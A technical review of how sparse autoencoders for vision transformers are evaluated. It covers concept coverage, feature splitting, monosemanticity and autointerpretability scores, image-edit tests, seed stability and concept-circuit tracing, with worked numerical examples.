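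The developers state that their suite improves "concept coverage efficiency" by a factor of 20 over ImageNet. The abstract doesn't define this term, but ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million images, which is 20 times 64,000. If efficiency means the number of concepts covered per image, the comparison is

$$\frac{K_{\text{suite}} / 64{,}000}{K_{\text{ImageNet}} / 1{,}280{,}000} = 20 \times \frac{K_{\text{suite}}}{K_{\text{ImageNet}}}$$

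where $K$ is the number of concepts each collection covers. The result is 20 if both collections cover the same number. In that case, the suite would need far fewer images than ImageNet but would not cover more concepts. This is only a plausible guess at the definition. In any case, efficiency isn't the same as coverage, and a very efficient collection may still contain no buoys.

Efficiency may also make it harder to tell what a feature responds to. With 64,000 images for 16,000 concepts, there are only four images per concept unless most images show several concepts. When a gull and the sea appear in the same image, a feature that responds to the image could be responding to either one.

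The other main claim is a 28.7% improvement in "interpretation accuracy" over existing concept sets. This comparison probably concerns the vocabulary more than the images, since it is between concept sets. The abstract doesn't explain how the developers judged accuracy, or whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. If accuracy started at 60%, a relative improvement would raise it to about 77%, while an improvement in percentage points would raise it to about 89%.

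Neither claim shows how many of the 16,000 concepts have a feature. If each feature gets one name, the number of concepts covered can't exceed the number of features in the dictionary. Chen and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, chose 6,144 features for a related tool. A dictionary of that size could use at most 38% of the vocabulary at any one layer. Some names may also be near-synonyms, since the *Inside the Visual Mind* slides give both "jumping" and "hopping" as examples.

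### Testing a vocabulary against the model

All three formulas depend on the list $C$, so a cue missing from the list can't lower any of the scores. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a test of the vocabulary that doesn't need one. The test erases every concept in the vocabulary from the model's representation of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same for too many images, the model must be using information that the vocabulary can't describe.

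The erasure relies on SpLiCE, which describes an image's CLIP vector as a combination of a few word vectors. This description is imperfect and can change the prediction before anything is erased. When that happens, the test doesn't count the image in the vocabulary's favor.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a vocabulary can pass while missing a cue. For example, if a vocabulary contains "bird" and "water" but not "reeds", erasing the first two will probably change most waterbird predictions, so the vocabulary passes. In the paper's own vocabulary, the less frequent of any two concepts with a similarity above 0.9 is also removed, which leaves 1,500 concepts at an intermediate stage. This removes synonyms, but it could also remove a rare cue that resembles a common concept.

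### Rediscovering objects and fish parts

Researchers can measure dictionary coverage by training an SAE without a set of labels, then checking whether it has features for them. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv3's ViT-L/16 in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million ImageNet patches, then tested them on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which people have outlined 150 classes of object.

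For each class, they fitted a separate simple classifier to each feature and kept the feature that best predicted the class on ADE20K's training images. They then measured this feature's average precision (AP) on the validation images. To calculate AP, they ranked all patches from highest to lowest by the feature's activation. For each patch that belonged to the class, they computed the share of patches from the top of the ranking down to and including that patch that belonged to the class, then averaged these shares. A class counted as covered if its AP was at least 0.3.

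| Method | Active features per patch | Unexplained variation | Mean AP | Dictionary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 62% | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 35% | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Ordinary SAE | 64.1 | 46% | 0.313 | 41.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 70% | 0.319 | 45.0% |

Both SAEs covered far more classes than the older methods. With k-means, one of those older methods, the best cluster for "person" was active on roads. Stevens and colleagues describe the Matryoshka SAE's coverage as 7.9% higher than the ordinary SAE's. This is a relative gain, equal to 3.3 percentage points or about five classes.

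The Matryoshka SAE had the highest coverage even though it left 70% of the variation in the activations unexplained. PCA left only 35% unexplained but covered few classes, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to coverage. The unexplained 70% could also contain a cue that isn't among ADE20K's classes.

The threshold of 0.3 is fairly lenient. It is well above chance for a class that occupies 1% of the patches, but a feature that barely reaches it is also active on many patches of other things. Switching off "water" without affecting "sky" would require a stricter threshold, which would lower coverage.

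Coverage was 24.5% for DINOv3's small ViT, 43.0% for the base model and 45.0% for the large one. All three were trained from the same larger model, so the researchers suspect that they learned the same concepts. If so, the smaller models represent many classes for which the SAE has no good feature. But the smaller models may instead have learned fewer concepts, and coverage alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

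In a second test, the researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on 56,300 pictures of fish and tested it on 4,600 others from FishVista, in which people have outlined ten body parts. It covered 90% of the parts, including the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. This is about twice the coverage of household objects in the ADE20K test, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The fish list had only ten entries, and the SAE was trained and tested on the same kind of picture, whereas the ADE20K test used an SAE trained on ImageNet.

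Parts that occupied more patches had better features, and rare parts were much harder to rediscover. Spurious cues that are small or rare, such as watermarks, are therefore likely to be harder to find.

ADE20K's classes also don't cover textures or facial expressions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests more broadly, using six datasets that cover objects, scenes, food, textures and emotions. It averages the scores so that each dataset counts equally. Otherwise, the 47 textures would hardly affect the result next to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

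### Are the concepts that users want in the dictionary?

Someone auditing a model usually starts with particular concepts in mind. To measure how well an SAE covers such concepts, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on ImageNet activations from a CLIP ViT-L/14. They named the features with CLIP-Dissect, then counted how many concepts on each of several lists had been assigned to features.

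| Concept list | Concepts on the list | Concepts assigned to a feature | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden (basic attributes and objects) | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet) | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet) | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

The SAE had several times as many features as any list had concepts, but it still missed 27% and 45% of the concepts on the two lists related to ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. The same SAE can cover 96% or 28% of the concepts depending on the list, so a coverage figure means little unless the list is specified.

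Part of the decline comes from how coverage is counted. CLIP-Dissect gives each feature only the name that matches it best. If "jumping" always scores slightly higher than "hopping", "hopping" counts as missing even though the dictionary has a suitable feature. Longer lists contain more near-synonyms, and many common English words presumably don't describe anything visible. The method can also count a concept as covered when the match is poor, because the best available name may still be wrong.

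### Why doesn't a larger dictionary solve the problem?

One reason is feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a general one. Suppose water occupies 5% of the patches in a dataset, and one feature is active on exactly these patches. Its AP is 1. In a larger dictionary, four features might each cover a different quarter of the water patches, without a single mistake. The AP of each is then

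$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.05 \approx 0.29$$

because the feature ranks a quarter of the water patches correctly and can't distinguish the rest from everything else. This is just below the threshold of 0.3, so the larger dictionary fails to cover "water", although every water patch activates one of its features.

Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, happens when a general feature is inactive on some of its examples because a more specific feature activates instead. Suppose the activation for a gull patch is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "bird" and one for gull-specific traits. An SAE could represent it with two features of strength 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2, or with a single "gull" feature that points diagonally between the two directions, with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has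 the lower penalty. The "bird" feature then responds to sparrows and ducks but not to gulls.

The same could happen to a spurious cue. If a "harbour" feature has absorbed part of "water", the "water" feature will still seem to detect water correctly in pictures of lakes and rivers. A researcher who switches it off may believe that the model can no longer use water, while harbours still push the prediction toward "waterbird".

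*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases more strictly. It treats a concept as a set of inputs and compares it with the set of inputs on which a feature is active. A feature *detects* a concept if it is active on every example of it. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. *Approximation* extends the comparison to possible activations outside the data. A feature that is active on every patch detects every concept, so detection alone is not a useful measure of coverage. In the examples above, the four water features together detect water but none does so alone, and the "bird" feature no longer detects birds.

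They also prove that, however large the dictionary, no set of features that must all be active can pick out certain concepts. In a ReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activation is a single number that encodes brightness. One feature can pick out all patches above a certain brightness, and two features that must both be active can pick out a middle range. But no such set can pick out patches that are either very dark or very bright without including those in between. In general, such a set can separate a concept only if no other inputs lie within the region that the concept's examples span.

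A researcher could avoid this limit by accepting either of two features instead of requiring both. The same approach would recombine the four water features. But the researcher would need to know which features belong together, and a larger dictionary has more possible combinations. With 6,144 features, about 18.9 million pairs are already possible. Zhang and colleagues also note that their results concern which features could exist, not which ones training will find.

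A larger dictionary can also make individual features less clear. Chen and colleagues tried different dictionary sizes for a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLP layers. Larger dictionaries explained more of the variation in CLIP's outputs, but their features were less monosemantic. The researchers chose 6,144 features as a compromise.

### Adding chosen concepts

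If training doesn't produce a feature for a concept, researchers can add one. Kulkarni and colleagues' solution is the concept-bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE), named after models that have to make their predictions from a list of named concepts. They build it in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary SAE.
2. Score each feature for interpretability and steerability. Interpretability is how well CLIP-Dissect's name fits. For steerability, they activate the feature while LLaVA, a multimodal language model, looks at a blank white image, and compare LLaVA's one-word description with the feature's name.
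3. Delete the features with the lowest combined scores.
4. Add an entry for each chosen concept that the remaining features lack, and train these entries to represent their concepts, restore the lost reconstruction accuracy and respond to steering.

Only 19% of the original features scored above average on both measures, and 36% scored below average on both. On average across several multimodal and image-generating models, the CB-SAE improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. But deleting the worst features alone would raise the average, so these figures don't show how well the new entries represent their concepts.

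The deletion step is risky in a search for unknown cues. If the vocabulary lacks "reeds", a feature that responds perfectly to reeds will get a poorly fitting name and a low interpretability score. Its steerability score may also be low, because LLaVA's answer "reeds" won't match the name. The method might therefore delete the feature that would have revealed the cue.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, train in the chosen concepts from the start. A vision-language model decides whether each concept is present in an image, and a segmentation model marks where it is. One part of the network learns to predict both from the activations, and then to rebuild as much of the activation as it can from these concepts. A second part with unsupervised "free" entries learns to add what is missing:

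$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{free}} = \lambda_1 \lVert \hat{h}_{\text{free}} + \hat{h}_{\text{concept}} - h \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert f_{\text{free}} \rVert_1$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}_{\text{concept}}$ and $\hat{h}_{\text{free}}$ are the two parts of the reconstruction, and $f_{\text{free}}$ contains the activations of the free entries. The free entries can still represent a cue that nobody chose, but someone has to find out what those entries mean. Ding and colleagues found meaningful entries by searching manually.

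The Concept-SAE paper tested whether the chosen concepts stay in the right place by training on facial concepts in CelebA and comparing the reconstruction errors for the background and the face. In three layers of a ResNet-18, the background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the face error, compared with a ratio of about 1 for an earlier method, so the concept entries mostly represented the face, as intended. The paper also trained Concept-SAE on a ViT-B/32 but didn't report this test for it, and attention may make it harder to keep concepts in place.

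Training in a concept guarantees that it has an entry, but the entry may not work well. If the vision-language model sometimes reports a gull because the image shows the sea, the "gull" entry will learn the same mistake. Like a linear probe, even an accurate "water" entry doesn't show that the ViT uses water to classify birds. Both methods also require someone to choose the concepts, so they work best for cues that people already suspect.

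### Does a missing feature clear the model?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a ViT represents a certain cue. If it does, the SAE has a matching feature 45% of the time, as with the ADE20K classes (assuming that DINOv3 represents all of them). If it doesn't, the researcher still finds an apparent match 5% of the time. The probability that the ViT represents the cue is then

$$\text{with a match: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.45}{0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.90, \qquad \text{without: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.55}{0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.37$$

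In this example, finding a feature is strong evidence that the model uses the cue, but not finding one lowers the probability only from 50% to 37%. For a rare cue that has a feature only 10% of the time, the probability would fall only to 49%. An auditor's failure to find a "watermark" feature in an SAE is therefore almost no reason to believe that the model ignores watermarks.

If the auditor can name the cue and has labelled images of it, a linear probe is a better test for its absence than an SAE. The probe can combine all the numbers in the activation, so it can detect a cue such as a watermark even if the SAE has spread it over many features or left it in the reconstruction error.

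## Do the features match concepts that people recognise?

An SAE can rebuild activations accurately from a few nearly perpendicular directions even if its features mean nothing to a person. This is easiest to show with artificial data, because the researchers choose the correct directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used activations of 100 numbers each, made by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Its SAEs were set up to match the data, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time.

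When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real images, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The SAEs would probably have missed a rare watermark. This test may be harder than finding directions in a real ViT, because directions interfere more in 100 dimensions than in 768.

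Nobody knows the correct directions in a real ViT, so researchers have to compare the features with what people see in the images, or with a substitute for human judgement.

### Do the images that activate a feature look alike?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a monosemanticity score (MS) for this:

$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n\, a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n\, a_m}$$

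Here $a_n$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate model, DINOv2. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. A feature that responded to close-ups of koalas scored 0.9.

To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers asked 71 online workers 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept. The majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

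SAE features score far higher than neurons on this measure. In every layer tested in CLIP's ViT-L, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1. In the last layer, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons, even when the SAE had only as many features as the layer had neurons. This is some of the strongest evidence that SAEs separate concepts that neurons mix together.

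However, part of the difference probably comes from sparsity itself. An SAE feature is inactive on most images, so only a few pairs of images count towards its score. A neuron is rarely at its minimum, so after rescaling almost every pair gets a substantial weight. The neuron's score is therefore close to the average similarity of random images, even if the images that activate it most all show koalas.

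A high score also doesn't show whether a feature responds to gulls or to the sea behind them, because the pictures would look alike in both cases.

### Can a language model predict where a feature is active?

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted another test from research on language models, the autointerpretability score (AIS). It measures whether a description of a feature is good enough to predict the feature's activations on new images. It resembles Meissen and colleagues' test of labels, but it predicts how strong the activation is in each part of an image. The procedure has five steps:

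1. Train an SAE on patch activations.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images that activate a feature most. Show a language model, the "explainer", the captions and activations for five of them, and ask it what the active squares have in common.
4. Give this explanation to a "simulator", which can be the same language model, along with captions from the other five images and from five random ones. The simulator predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
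5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A score of 1 means the predictions follow the activations perfectly, and 0 means they are useless.

The researchers trained 27 SAEs with 12,288 features each, one for every combination of three kinds of SAE, three image encoders and three datasets. One kind, the matching-pursuit SAE, picks the best feature for a patch, subtracts its contribution and repeats this 100 times. The encoders were DINOv2, an ordinary ViT and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The datasets were CUB, 100 classes from ImageNet, and Caltech 101, which contains pictures of everyday objects and animals. For each SAE, the researchers scored up to 200 features with high average activation.

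| Kind of SAE | Features active per patch | Variation explained | Highest similarity of two directions | Average AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 93–99% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.35 |

Each average in the last column covers the nine SAEs of that kind. All 27 SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but the average AIS of individual SAEs ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

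Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics do not predict the AIS and, in most cases, do not predict one another. The coefficients below are calculated from their results for the 27 SAEs. "Distance from data" measures how far the dictionary's directions are from the nearest real activations.

| Metrics compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AIS and monosemanticity score | −0.33 |
| AIS and variation explained | 0.22 |
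| AIS and share of active features | −0.18 |
| AIS and highest similarity of two directions | −0.16 |
| AIS and distance from data | 0.04 |
| Share of active features and highest similarity | −0.91 |
| Distance from data and highest similarity | −0.86 |
| Share of active features and distance from data | 0.79 |

The researchers count a correlation as high if its absolute value is at least 0.6. None of the correlations with the AIS is close to that threshold. The correlation of −0.91 is high, but its sign is the opposite of what the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Under that hypothesis, sparse activations and nearly perpendicular directions should occur together, but the sparser SAEs contained directions that were almost duplicates.

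These coefficients may not apply to other SAEs. They come mostly from comparing three kinds of SAE with very different settings, and two of them were hardly sparse. A typical patch activated about 6,000 features in the ReLU SAEs and 2,500 in the TopK SAEs, although a patch's activation contains at most 768 numbers. By comparison, Fel and colleagues' dictionary used eight features per token on average.

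The −0.33 for the monosemanticity score has a further problem. Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of image pairs, while Pach and colleagues divide by the total weight of the pairs. Suppose a feature is fully active on 10 of 1,000 images, and these 10 have a similarity of 0.9. Pach and colleagues' formula gives 0.9, but the other gives

$$\frac{10 \times 9 \times 0.9}{1{,}000 \times 999} \approx 0.00008$$

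Their version therefore gives low scores to features that are rarely active, no matter how similar the images are. This may explain why the matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest average AIS but the lowest monosemanticity scores.

### How well does this score match people's judgement?

Chiaburu and colleagues asked volunteers to do the same two tasks, explaining and predicting, for two features from an SAE trained on pictures of birds, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. The volunteers saw the images instead of captions, and 16 of the 21 gave usable answers. Over 14 images, the correlation between the volunteers' scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model's predictions were better on average, scoring 0.88 for water and 0.66 for branches, compared with 0.63 and 0.51 for the volunteers.

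Most volunteers recognised both concepts. Both belong to the background, so this is encouraging for anyone looking for spurious cues in a bird classifier. But every feature in the study had a clear meaning, so we don't know whether a low AIS identifies features that people find meaningless.

The language models can also cause a low score. With one SAE, the average AIS was 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma and 0.35 with a larger one. Shuffling the captions lowered it to −0.01, which confirms that the predictions depend on the captions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that such choices are the main source of variation in autointerpretability scores for SAEs trained on language models. The captions are another weak point in vision, since a description of textures and colours is unlikely to mention traces of JPEG compression. Even a feature that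 responds to these traces with perfect consistency might score close to zero.

The AIS does provide some support for using SAEs. In the final layer of DINOv2, a ReLU SAE's features had an average AIS of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the original neurons. The difference was larger at layer 5, where the scores were 0.40 and 0.28. These gains are much smaller than those in Pach and colleagues' study.

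### Changing one thing in the picture

Neither of these scores can reliably distinguish a gull feature from a sea feature if the two always appear together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, address this problem with pairs of images that differ in only one respect. For the first set, synCUB, they used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird, such as making a plain breast spotted, while keeping the bird's pose and the background. For the second, synCOCO, they removed one type of object, such as umbrellas, from photographs of everyday scenes. An automatic classifier and then a person checked the edits.

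Before using the pairs, the researchers matched features to the attributes that people had labelled in the original images. They allowed up to three features per attribute, because an SAE may split a concept across several features. Suppose 100 images show water. Feature A is active on 60 of them, feature B on 50 and feature C on 30, and none is active on any other image. The method picks A first, then drops those 60 images and picks the feature that best matches the other 40. If C covers 30 of these and B only 5, it picks C, even though B is the better match on its own. The F1 score rises from 0.75 for A alone to 0.95 for A and C together. The method stops when adding another feature would not raise the score.

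The image pairs then show whether the matched features respond to the attribute itself:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the attribute that an edit adds is active. Each pair counts as 1 if the edit takes these features from none active to at least one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same measure for the attribute that the edit removes. A perfect score is therefore 2 for replacing one attribute with another and 1 for only removing an object.

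For example, a feature matched to "umbrella" might respond to wet streets instead. Umbrellas and wet streets often appear together, so the feature could still match the labels well. But if the umbrella disappears from the picture and the street stays wet, the feature stays active and the pair adds nothing to the score.

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. With CLIP, medium-sized dictionaries usually did best. For birds, matching peaked at 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, and the TAPAScore followed a similar pattern. Matching for TopK kept improving up to 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, so the larger TopK dictionaries had features that matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed.

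On everyday scenes, matching improved as the number of features increased, then levelled off at around 512 to 1,024. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for BatchTopK and TopK. For JumpReLU it fell only at 4,096 features, and for Matryoshka it was highest at 2,048.

Most of the dictionaries described earlier are much larger than this, with up to 65,536 features. They may not be too large, because Klotz and colleagues trained on narrower collections of images, with one vector per image. The scenes seemed to need more features than the birds did, so the best size for ImageNet may be even larger. All the SAEs matched the labels much less well than linear probes did, so the activations contained information that the matched features missed.

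The researchers also checked whether several metrics could distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations. Their matching score was clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations, and the TAPAScore was close to zero for both. The average monosemanticity score barely changed, which supports the suspicion that a high monosemanticity score can come from something other than what the SAE has learned.

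### How much depends on the image model?

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five ViT-B encoders and compared them on seven metrics. The choice of encoder explained over 90% of the variance on three of the metrics and over 60% on five. The SAE's settings had the largest effect only on reconstruction error. Researchers often test an SAE on a single ViT and attribute the result to the SAE, when much of it may be due to the ViT.

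Features from SAEs trained on the masked autoencoder (MAE) showed no more spatial structure than chance, while those for the other four encoders were strongly structured. A map of where a feature is active may therefore be useful for DINO but not for MAE, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations well. *Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for claims about visual representations, also found that MAE was the exception among six encoders. In all six, the patches around an object contained information about what the object was, so a feature active on the background may not represent the background.

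*ViSAEBench* also reports a Spearman correlation of −0.70 between reconstruction error and how well performance on later tasks is preserved. Gohil and colleagues conclude that the two diverge across encoders, so reconstruction error can't be used alone to compare SAEs. It's unclear how the correlation supports this, because one would also expect a negative correlation if SAEs with lower error preserved performance better. The conclusion makes sense if a higher value on the performance metric means more damage, but the abstract doesn't specify this. The paper also found that monosemanticity didn't predict how well the features distinguished similar classes; for example, a feature can respond consistently to birds without helping to tell a gull from a tern.

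### Would a random dictionary do as well?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations from language models. They kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. One version froze the decoder's directions, and another froze the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions change, but they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

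The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on three tests. They scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automatic explanations, 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts in the model's output. The researchers suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will always contain some that match a concept by chance.

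However, the soft-frozen SAEs are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can combine 0.8 of the old direction with 0.6 of a new one, which leaves a lot of room for learning. SAEs with a completely frozen part did worse. They explained about 60% of the variation, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

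Chiaburu and colleagues may have run a similar experiment on vision models by accident. In their ReLU SAEs, the highest similarity between two directions was 0.3146 on all three datasets with DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three with either ViT or SigLIP. Training on different images and encoders would be unlikely to produce identical values. The values are also about what 12,288 random directions would give in 384 dimensions for DINOv2 and 768 for the other two. Training may therefore have left many directions close to their random starting values. Yet these SAEs had a much higher average AIS than the TopK SAEs.

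Other comparisons favour trained SAEs. Olson and colleagues listed the ImageNet classes that activated each feature in DINOv2 and found the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of words, that contained them all. They then scored each feature by the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activated it. A feature that is active on every class of whale and nothing else scores 1. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the 61,440 original neurons. However, the 479 are only about one in a thousand SAE features, and the test is easier than Korznikov and colleagues' because nothing in the random vectors was trained.

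Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) compared SAEs trained on an ordinary language model with SAEs trained on a copy with its random starting weights. The SAEs from the ordinary model scored significantly higher on most metrics, so the scores do reflect something that model learned. But Chanin tested the benchmark's metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two of them. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, was meant to measure something very close to what researchers want from SAEs in vision.

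### Does the dictionary depend on the random seed?

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights and often the order of its training data. If two SAEs are trained on the same activations with different seeds and only one has a feature for watermarks, a researcher's conclusions about the ViT will depend on chance.

To measure this, researchers compare the directions in the two dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, calculates the share of features whose closest match in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.7. This threshold is demanding, because the closest match among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

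Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a stable dictionary. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while dictionaries from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones. The experiments used limited computing power, so longer training might help.

*Archetypal SAE* found unstable dictionaries in vision models. By contrast, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, which processes both images and text, with a new seed and a new data order, and corresponding features had an average similarity of 0.93. But over 99% of the features kept the same position in the dictionary. Independent random starts would have put them in a different order, so both SAEs probably started from the same dictionary. If so, the result shows that training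 is stable from a shared start, not that two independent SAEs would find the same features.

Instability may also matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features account for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns, which suggests that this evidence comes from language models. They also showed with artificial data that two SAEs can find the same small region of activation space but divide it differently. For example, one SAE might have features for "blue water" and "green water", and another for "bright water" and "dark water". No feature in one matches a feature in the other, but both pairs could represent the same range of colours. Someone looking for a water cue should therefore compare groups of features instead of single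 ones.

There are also ways to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues combined distinct features from several seeds into one SAE, which was more stable and explained as much of the variation. Archetypal SAEs build their directions from real activations, so the seed affects the result less. But even a stable feature can combine two concepts that nearly always appear together.

### Can a small change to the image switch features on or off?

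Chiaburu and colleagues cite research on language models by Li and colleagues as evidence that SAE concepts are fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can alter which concepts are active while barely affecting the model itself. The rule for selecting features makes this possible. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features for each patch, and the top three scores for one patch are 2.00 for "feathers", 1.21 for "water" and 1.20 for "sky". If slight noise raises the score for "sky" to 1.22, "sky" replaces "water". Anyone who looks only at the active features would conclude that the ViT had stopped representing water.

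Klotz and colleagues' results for images are somewhat reassuring, because when they edited one attribute, the features matched to the other attributes stayed stable. But they didn't design their edits to disrupt the SAE's features, so the results don't rule out a barely visible change that would keep the SAE from detecting a spurious cue.

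## How are concepts traced through the layers to a prediction?

A feature can match a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the answer. For example, an attention head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied responded to marks on chest X-rays, but switching it off had no more effect on the answer for images with a mark than for images without one.

Researchers build concept circuits to find out which features later layers use. These are graphs whose nodes are features at different layers and whose edges represent the estimated strength of one feature's influence on another. Following the edges backward from "waterbird" should show whether the prediction came from "webbed foot", "water" or both.

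### Ablation and attribution

The most direct way to measure a feature's influence is ablation. The researcher sets the feature to zero, runs the rest of the model and records how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every feature. Attribution estimates the effect for all features at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature's activation changes slightly:

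$$\text{attribution}_k = f_k \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_k}$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $m$ is the output of interest, such as the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score. The following made-up example shows three features for a picture of a duck on a lake.

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Average activation | Attribution relative to average |
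|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 0.05 |
| "Water" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| "Webbed foot" | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The "water" feature contributes most to the prediction. The "bird" feature is by far the most active but contributes least, because every picture in the dataset shows a bird and the feature does little to distinguish one type from the other.

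The last column replaces $f_k$ with the difference between the activation and its average. This corresponds to mean ablation, which sets a feature to its average value instead of zero. Many researchers prefer mean ablation because a model trained only on pictures with birds may behave strangely when the "bird" feature is set to zero.

Attribution assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as a feature's activation falls to zero (or to its average). Suppose a later feature, "lake scene", rises with "water" until "water" reaches 1 and then stays level. If "water" has an activation of 1.5, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although setting "water" to zero would switch "lake scene" off. Ablation gets this case right, but it can fail when two features have the same effect. If either "water" or "reeds" is enough to activate "lake scene", removing only one of them changes nothing,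 and a researcher who tests features one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

### ViSAE's circuit tracing

The idea of a circuit is older than its use with SAEs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues analysed the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, to show how simple features combine into more complex ones. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) describe the Visual Concept Connectome (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) as a way to trace and draw the interactions between features across all layers. Another method, *Granular Concept Circuits*, builds a circuit for one concept at a time by repeatedly testing how strongly neurons are connected. But neurons are often polysemantic, so a circuit made of them can be hard to read.

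ViSAE, the toolbox from *Inside the Visual Mind*, uses SAE features instead. To find out what a feature at one layer does to the features at the next, it goes through these steps:

1. Encode the activations at the first layer with that layer's SAE.
2. Set the activation of one feature to zero.
3. Decode the result to get an edited version of the activations.
4. Run the next block of the ViT (its attention and MLP) on the edited activations.
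5. Encode the block's output with the next SAE and record how far each feature has fallen.

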